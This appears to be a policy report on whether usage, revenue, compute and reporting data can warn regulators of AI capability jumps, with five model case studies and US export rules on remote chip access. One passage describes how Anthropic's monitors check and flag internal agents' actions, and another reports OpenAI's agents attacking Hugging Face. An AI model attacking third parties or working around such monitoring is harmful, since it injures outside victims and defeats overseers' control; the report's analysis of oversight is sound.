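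Such an estimate would have two weaknesses. The first is that people mostly give a model tasks they expect it to handle, so the sample changes as their expectations change. The second is that Claude was grading Claude's work. The study was also out of date when it appeared. Its transcripts came from just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, so by January it described Anthropic's previous models.

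Most usage statistics are even weaker evidence of capability. In its September 2025 study, Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude.ai with its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the level expected from its population, and India's was 0.27 times. Both countries had the same models, so use can differ 17-fold with no difference in capability. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that about 44% of API traffic involved coding, compared with 36% on Claude.ai, and that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated. A rise in the automated share might mean that customers trust the model with more tasks, or that they have finished connecting it to their own software.

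### Signs of copying

Distillation, which lets a small training run gain ability from a larger model, is easiest to see in the larger model's traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

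The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would be unremarkable for a business, so Anthropic had to identify accounts that belonged together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests in coordinated bursts. Request data from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The prompts also followed a pattern. One request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of accounts and aimed at one narrow skill, look like someone collecting training data. The copiers made detection harder by buying access from proxy services, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

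The MiniMax case is the best example of traffic giving advance notice of a new model, although the model was another company's. Anthropic caught MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the dates against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An official with that log could have predicted that MiniMax's next model would improve at agentic coding, in which the model plans and carries out many programming steps itself. The log would not have shown how well the copying had worked.

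Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has reasons to stress the threat. But it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports further accusations in September. In that month's threat report, the only case to involve Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable class, was an attempt at distillation.

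### When token volume triples

Suppose a regulator receives monthly totals from a developer, and the number of tokens triples within a year. The total is a product:

tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

At the start, 1 million users each send 200 requests a month, at 5,000 tokens per request. The table gives four made-up explanations for the rise.

| Explanation | Users | Requests per user | Tokens per request | Total tokens |
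|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 200 | 5,000 | 1 trillion |
| Price cut | 1.5 million | 400 | 5,000 | 3 trillion |
| Longer reasoning | 1 million | 200 | 15,000 | 3 trillion |
| Product launch | 2 million | 300 | 5,000 | 3 trillion |
| Capability gain | 1.2 million | 250 | 10,000 | 3 trillion |

The total is the same every time, so by itself it is almost useless as a sign of capability. With the three factors, an official can at least work out where the growth came from. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its own growth divided by the logarithm of 3. In the last row, users account for 17% of the rise, requests for 20% and tokens per request for 63%. That could mean that customers now trust the model with longer jobs, or that a new programming product sends it a whole folder of files with each request.

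The official could make a better comparison by looking at customers who used both the old and new models for the same kind of task, and checking whether the new model completes more of it without their stepping in. The known dates of price cuts and product launches also help. If the rise began a month before the price fell, the price cut didn't start it.

Longer reasoning makes API traffic harder to interpret because it can give customers more capability from the same model weights. A capability gain can also reduce traffic. If a new model completes a task in one attempt and the old one needed three, traffic for that task falls by two-thirds until customers find more work for the model.

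### Anthropic's fivefold rise in revenue

Revenue also depends on price, a fourth factor. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Epoch AI explains that annualised figures extrapolate recent revenue, for example from the last month, over a year. So $47 billion a year is about $3.9 billion a month.

The company's accounts support the figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter, or about $46 billion a year. But annualised revenue is a poor guide to a full year's revenue when a company is growing this fast. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for 2025 at $4.59 billion, about half the annualised rate at the end of that year.

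ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, attributes the growth to demand for the models, adoption by businesses and new products such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Anthropic doesn't divide the growth among these causes, so we can't conclude from the growth alone that Claude became far more capable in five months.

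Anthropic's customer figures allow a rough split of its revenue between new and existing customers. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Its total revenue over 12 months was about 13 times as high. If the two figures cover the same customers and periods, existing customers supplied roughly 70% of the latest revenue.

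A rush of new users therefore can't explain most of the growth, but several other causes could. Existing customers may have given Claude to more of their staff or bought more products. Among customers spending at least $100,000, the share using both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications rose from around 30% to over 50% in nine months. Anthropic may also have taken business from competitors. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes an apparent acceleration in the whole field's revenue to Anthropic and thinks the company's growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve, so its revenue depended partly on when new chips arrived.

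Revenue growth then slowed, but capability growth did not. Ekonomist's Turkish report *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* gives quarterly revenue growth of 132%, 144% and 47% for the first three quarters of 2026. METR estimated that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An official who used revenue growth as a proxy for capability growth would have reported a slowdown in the third quarter, when Anthropic was finishing models stronger than any it sold.

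### The use that customer traffic misses

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of that acceleration and attributed most of it to AI doing AI research. The relevant records are the developer's own, since neither a FLOP count nor customer traffic would have revealed this cause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that public benchmarks can measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up development of the next one.

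In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a first attempt at measuring how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

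*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. Anthropic sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level.

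The index relies on AI to rate AI's work, an obvious problem that Anthropic acknowledges. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that no standard method exists, so another developer's 26% might mean something different. The index can also exaggerate sudden changes. A task is counted, in full, only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks across that threshold at once. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that an official should want to know the cause.

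Asking staff is simpler but less dependable. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure deserves the same doubts that METR (2026) had raised in May about a similar staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, which it criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated estimates of how much AI raises their productivity.

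*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a wider set of measures for companies, non-profits and others to track. They include the capital share of research spending (roughly, the share spent on computing and equipment rather than people), how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems undermine human control. The first has the advantage of coming from ordinary accounts. Anthropic's filing allows a very rough version. Compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were 4.3 times those of a year earlier, while the number of employees grew 2.7-fold. But those expenses include the cost of serving customers, so a regulator would need the research expenses separately.

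Charnock and colleagues' measure, the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, should also be practical. Anthropic broke down its research compute by purpose for one week in July 2026 and found that about 6% went to safety work. A company that can do that can probably separate inference on unreleased models from inference on released ones.

Outsiders still need to be able to check the result. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. For METR's investigation, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers, but it cut a good deal from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam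 McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. A regulator with a right to the uncut report would learn more than the public can.

### From log entry to warning

A developer can have the evidence in its logs without anyone noticing it. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. Software checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Finding anything important in the rest depends on the software.

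Evidence of an incident can be in a company's logs for days before the company recognises it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. By then, its logs had held evidence of the attack for nine days. METR's *Featured Research* dates its independent report on the agents' behaviour to 26 August.

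| Case | When it happened | When someone noticed | Detailed public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 hacking campaign | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm, written with Claude | From mid-May 2026 | By August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Victim by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 26 August 2026 |

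A reporting duty could shorten the last step, from discovery to disclosure. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic was already working with the authorities during its ten-day investigation, so officials did not have to wait until November. In the Hugging Face case, a duty to report as soon as an attack is discovered would have required OpenAI to give notice on 20 July at the earliest, four days after the victim had made the attack public.

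## Would these data have warned of the capability jumps of 2024 to 2026?

This section considers five models: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A record counts as a warning if someone reading it before the model's public announcement would have had good reason to expect a clear advance from that developer. Lead time is the time from the record's date to the announcement. The verdicts, lead times and calculations of what a site could have trained are this report's reconstructions from dated records, not the sources' findings.

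Customer traffic could not have given warning before a model's release, because customers can't use a model until it is offered to them. That leaves data on hardware, money and training runs, plus whatever a regulator could have demanded from a developer or its compute provider.

### o1: a new method

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. It scored 77% on graduate-level science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o, mostly because of a new way of training the model to reason at length.

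Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) helps explain why such a change barely shows up in a FLOP count. Before the new methods, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. At that ratio, tripling pre-training compute almost triples a model's total training compute, while tripling post-training compute adds only about 2%, which is too little to trigger any sensible alarm.

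The public hardware records would have directed attention to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, rather than to OpenAI, which developed o1. On 2 September 2024, ten days before o1 came out, xAI's Colossus 1 became the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. xAI also released the first model that Epoch AI estimates took over 10²⁶ FLOP to train, Grok-3, in February 2025. A regulator waiting for a model to cross 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have received no warning until both o1 and R1 were already in use.

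Confidential cloud records might not have helped much, because reinforcement learning is easily mistaken for inference. OpenAI's own test scores would have shown the jump, so requiring developers to report large gains between successive versions of a model, regardless of compute, could have given warning of it. Without knowing when OpenAI first got good results, we can't tell how early that warning would have come.

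### DeepSeek-R1: a third of the EU's threshold

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1, and reported scores close to o1's in mathematics and programming. R1 didn't advance the frontier, but it widened access to it because anyone could download R1's weights.

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3. It reported that V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

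6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By DeepSeek's own figures, V3's final training run used a third of the compute in the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ in the American executive order. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use twice as much compute as V3 to reach even the EU's threshold. These figures leave out DeepSeek's experiments.

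R1 was below both thresholds, though not far below the EU's. Mertens and colleagues' data imply that a model can easily perform like one trained with 6.4 times its compute. A regulator allowing for that would have set the EU's threshold at about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵. V3 would have been above that threshold, but so would a great many harmless models.

A regulator outside China could not demand DeepSeek's records. Its best evidence that something like R1 was coming was o1, from which every competitor could see that the method worked.

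### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: the alarm on the wrong model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. It had increased training compute about 100-fold with each previous whole-number version of GPT, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 "very likely" used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain.

GPT-4.5 had a larger training run than GPT-5 but was a smaller advance. Its test score was lower than its estimated compute would have predicted. GPT-5 set a new state of the art and beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. By an early rule of thumb for the index, that is about four doublings of METR's time horizon. Some of those 20 points came from o1 and its successors, so they measure progress over the whole period, not just GPT-5's contribution.

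Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same spending on post-training could match its performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark. The $200 million figure is also uncertain, since a footnote suggests that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

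A rule that flagged any developer exceeding its own largest training run would have flagged GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Compute and capability were mismatched in other models too. Epoch AI points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

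According to Epoch AI, OpenAI chose the smaller run largely for practical and commercial reasons. Reinforcement learning on a bigger model needs more experiments and more data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. These reasons would not appear in a record of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher who thought that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs (the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". An official who reasoned the same way before GPT-5 would have correctly concluded that a giant run was unlikely, and might then have stopped worrying about a jump in capability.

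Total research spending would have been a better guide here than the size of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, though it bases both figures on press projections and calls them quite uncertain. The extra money went largely on experiments, which produced the better methods, but one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

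With confidential access to cloud records, monitors could have obtained a provider's accurate count of the compute used in both runs. But the larger count for GPT-4.5 would have reinforced the mistaken impression that it was the model to watch, and only the test scores would have corrected that impression.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump of disputed size

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's test results, measures the jump as more than eight months of ordinary progress within two months. Anthropic gave the "large increase in capabilities" as its reason for not making the model generally available.

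The size of the jump is less clear in cybersecurity, the skill that caused the alarm. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. But *How good is Mythos?* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. Scoring the attack as pass or fail made the last four steps look like a large jump. Epoch AI also reports sceptics noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced, matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks.

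By October 2026, nobody had published an estimate of the training compute for Mythos Preview, and there was only speculation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP based on Anthropic's total supply of compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* replies that the long-run trend would predict roughly 10²⁷, in which case the amount of compute alone wouldn't explain an unusual jump. It also considers whether Anthropic may have used more compute than its own trend would predict, since leaked information described a new tier of models, called Capybara, larger than the company's Opus models.

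Capacity records show that Anthropic could have done a run of that size. Its New Carlisle site had 300,000 H100-equivalents by 23 June 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, those chips would do 10²⁷ FLOP in about 48 days, so the run could have finished in August 2025, eight months before the announcement. But no public record shows that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview there, or when the training took place. A regulator could have said at any time from August 2025 to April 2026 that a much larger Claude was possible, but could not have used these records to predict when it would appear.

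Investment announcements are misleading in a different way. Anthropic announced its $50 billion investment plan five months before Mythos Preview. The dates alone would have made this look like a successful warning, but the chips began to arrive only after the model was out.

A regulator could have had useful warning from Anthropic's own records. Internal use began 42 days before the public announcement, and the early signs appeared before that, during training.

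### GPT-6 Astra: a bigger run at a visible site

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Its improvement at operating a computer was smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra took only about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. All these results come from OpenAI.

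According to Axios, OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives dates for the site's construction, so Astra is the one case in which the hardware can be traced from the start of construction to the finished model.

| Date | Record | Days before Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
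| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins at Abilene | 825 |
| 26 September 2025 | First building in operation; Epoch AI forecasts a larger run for "GPT-6" | 342 |
| 24 December 2025 | Second building in operation, 255,000 H100-equivalents in all | 253 |
| 11 March 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive says a model is training at Abilene | 176 |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has Critical cyber capability | 27 |
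| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has | 2 |

Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 GPUs, so 100,000 would roughly fill two. Those two buildings could perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. This figure is a reconstruction of only what the hardware allowed, as no estimate for Astra itself had been published by October 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

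Even reported chip counts need checking. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) has 100,000 GPUs in its headline but 100,000 "server racks" in its text. A rack of the type it names holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, far more than Abilene could power.

The March entry in the table was a strong public signal, but it probably concerned GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-6. On 11 March, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was training "right now" at Abilene what he thought would be the best model in the world (transcript in Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*; date from Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Thompson (2026), in *GPT 6*, a running compilation of news about the model, took him to mean GPT-6. But OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence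 Age* (2026) later revealed that GPT-5.5 had trained at Abilene, and Thompson's timeline has that model finishing in March. GPT-5.5 came out 43 days after Altman spoke.

Epoch AI's forecast is better evidence because Epoch AI published it almost a year ahead. It argued that developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly that, within about a year, this would no longer take little compute compared with the rest of training. OpenAI would then have to go back to larger runs, and its next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI said data shortages might prevent this. OpenAI's later description of Astra fits the forecast, though Epoch AI had predicted only the size of the run, not hacking skills.

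Financing data would have added little warning. OpenAI had raised $110 billion by late February 2026, about six months before Astra, but by then the first two buildings at Abilene were already running.

Under a confidential access arrangement, a provider could report the end of a training run, but the time between that point and the model's release is shrinking. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, about seven months before its release. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only weeks, if Thompson has the date right. He estimates, without giving a source, that Astra's pre-training ended around July 2026. Astra was also the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training, and their work could have looked like ordinary inference on a provider's bill.

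Test results provided the most specific warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, within a day of the company reaching its conclusion and a few days after the tests that supported it. According to a press report that Thompson quotes, Altman had already demonstrated Astra to policymakers in Washington in the last days of July, about five weeks before release.

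### The verdicts

| Model | Announced | Verdict on public records (reconstructed) | Lead time | What confidential access might have added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | Missed | None | OpenAI's test scores, at an unknown date |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Missed | None | Very little for an authority outside China |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Missed; a compute alarm would have reacted to GPT-4.5 | None | FLOP counts that confirmed the wrong ranking; test scores that corrected it |
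| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Cannot be judged | Cannot be calculated | At least 42 days, from the start of internal use |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Warned of a larger run, not of its results | 253 days from hardware, 342 from Epoch AI's forecast | About five weeks, from the demonstration to officials |

Our conclusions about Mythos Preview and Astra differ, although both developers were expanding their data centres. OpenAI has since confirmed where it trained Astra and that the run was its largest, so we can check the earlier signs against the outcome. Anthropic has not confirmed where it trained Mythos Preview or whether that run was its largest.

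Better post-training accounted for much of the gain in the three jumps these data would not have predicted. The one jump they would have warned of came when a developer returned to a bigger training run. Compute records seem to be informative when developers are mainly scaling up and misleading when they are mainly changing methods, and an official cannot tell from the records alone which is happening.

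### Choosing the signal afterwards

The right evidence is easy to pick out in hindsight. Abilene is in the table above because OpenAI trained Astra there, but in 2024 and 2025 it was one of dozens of sites under construction, and many of those have not led to any particular model.

Thompson's compilation shows the problem because it preserves signs that turned out to be poor. In March 2024, a former Google engineer relayed a complaint from someone at Microsoft about the "GPT-6 training cluster project". The project supposedly had to be spread over several regions because more than 100,000 H100s in one state would bring down the power grid. Anyone relying on that to prepare for GPT-6 would have looked for a network of sites. Two and a half years later, Astra trained on more than 100,000 newer GPUs, which use more power than H100s, at a single site in Texas.

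Epoch AI has also corrected some of its figures after publishing them. In spring 2026, it listed Abilene with four buildings in operation and 500,000 H100-equivalents. On 22 April it learned from a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, that only 200 MW was running. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it corrected the entry to two buildings, and so about half the compute. Twelve days earlier, it had cut its figure for the finished Meta Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. A fair test would use only the numbers available on each date, including their errors. The 253 days in the table come from the corrected series, so they overstate how well the method would have worked.

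### When everything is rising

Capacity and spending grew throughout these two years, so both had risen before almost any jump. A useful test would compare their growth before jumps with their growth in quarters when no jump occurred.

Epoch AI's series for the largest single data centre covers eight quarters, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second of 2026. Four of them contain a capability jump, counted here as the announcement of o1, R1, GPT-5 or Mythos Preview. The record for the largest site rose in three of those four quarters and in three of the four without a jump, so a new record would not have helped to identify the quarters with jumps. In two of the three quarters that had both a jump and a new record, the record came after the model. Eight quarters are far too few for statistics, and the division is debatable, since OpenAI announced the strong reasoning model o3 in one of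 the quarters counted as having no jump.

An analyst could instead look for departures from the steady growth. Epoch AI's trend line doubles about every seven months. The first two trend values below are Epoch AI's, and the other two extend the line at that rate.

| Model | Largest data centre at the time | Who was behind it | H100-equivalents | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 | 100,000 |
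| DeepSeek-R1 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| GPT-5 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 690,000 | 660,000 |

On every date the record was close to the trend or well below it, and there was only one case where the site belonged to or served the developer that made the jump. An official in September 2024 couldn't have drawn the trend line anyway, because it depends on data from the following two years.

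Counts of large models have the same defect. After Grok-3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. An alert triggered by each new model above that threshold would soon go off every few weeks, whether or not anything important had happened.

A regulator could avoid both problems by recording its predictions in advance. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said 400,000 GPUs will come online for the model that follows Astra. The eight buildings at Abilene could hold about that many, at 50,000 each, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November 2026. A regulator could record now how much better it expects OpenAI's next model to be, on which tests and by what date. It would also need to record predictions for developers with no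 new hardware. Without those, a correct prediction about OpenAI would be very weak evidence that compute data can warn of capability jumps.

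## What must companies report today, and what is it used for?

In the five cases, the best evidence was in developers' own test scores and confidential records of training runs, which an authority can get only by law or by agreement. Since 2023, governments have created several reporting duties for AI developers, chip sellers and data centres, but designed most of them to enforce export controls or check compliance. The United States has already dropped the duties that came closest to providing early warning.

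### The American duties that lapsed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report how they protected the model's weights and what they had found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster they acquired that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips in 16-bit format.

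In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would also have required them to report any foreign customer whose order could be used to train a large model with potential uses in hacking.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed requiring AI developers and owners of large clusters to report regularly. FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers* reports that BIS had run a pilot survey earlier that year and concluded that the information was "vital" for making sure powerful models were safe and secure. The reports would have covered training, ownership of the model weights, red-teaming results and cybersecurity. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify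 BIS of any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

This proposal would have given officials forecasts as well as records. It would probably have required OpenAI to disclose its plan for GPT-6 Astra before training began, because the two buildings at Abilene could do 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. But it would not have helped with o1, which came out before any known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, or with R1, whose developer is Chinese.

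Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the order's reporting duties and removed the instruction that led to the September proposal and to the part of the January proposal on large training runs. The proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers were based on an earlier order, signed by Trump in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

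### Renting American chips abroad

The main American reporting duties now concern chips in other countries. Export rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips, but apparently not from renting them. The National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China.

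The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.

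TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip capacity in US export rules:

TPP = top speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. In 8-bit format it is twice as fast, but each operation uses half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. An official can therefore measure a data centre's capacity without knowing which format its customers use.

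The National Law Review calculates how many chips it takes to pass the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

To convert the threshold into training compute, we divide by the bit length. In 16-bit format, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips do 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and:

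10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 386 days

About 760 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Using 8-bit format would halve both times.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold "notably low", and an earlier rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let exporters send more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold is still high enough to train important models. DeepSeek reported using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final training run of V3, the model behind R1. At the same speed, a restricted company that rented just under 12 million TPP could match that total in a little over four months, without anyone needing a licence for the chips under this control.

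### Linked sites and customers' customers

The rule adds up a customer's capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid it by dividing that capacity between buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data. It is less clear whether operators must add up the capacity of different customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 5 million TPP from the same data centre, none passes the threshold alone, but together they have 15 million.

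The duty also continues after delivery. A data centre in Singapore might buy its chips for local customers and later rent them to a Chinese company. If the Chinese company's access exceeds the threshold, BIS treats this as a new transfer, so whoever controls the chips needs a licence even though the hardware hasn't moved. Operators therefore need a continuous record of how much capacity each restricted customer can use, which few export rules have required before.

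Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains, helps to train or supplies models for a restricted company. To apply the rule, a data centre has to know something about what its customer is doing, and it will probably have to rely on contracts and declarations.

Chip sellers have to ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, and in particular whether restricted owners control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to collect the information. But they keep most of it themselves and only have to be able to produce it for BIS, so officials don't regularly see who is renting what.

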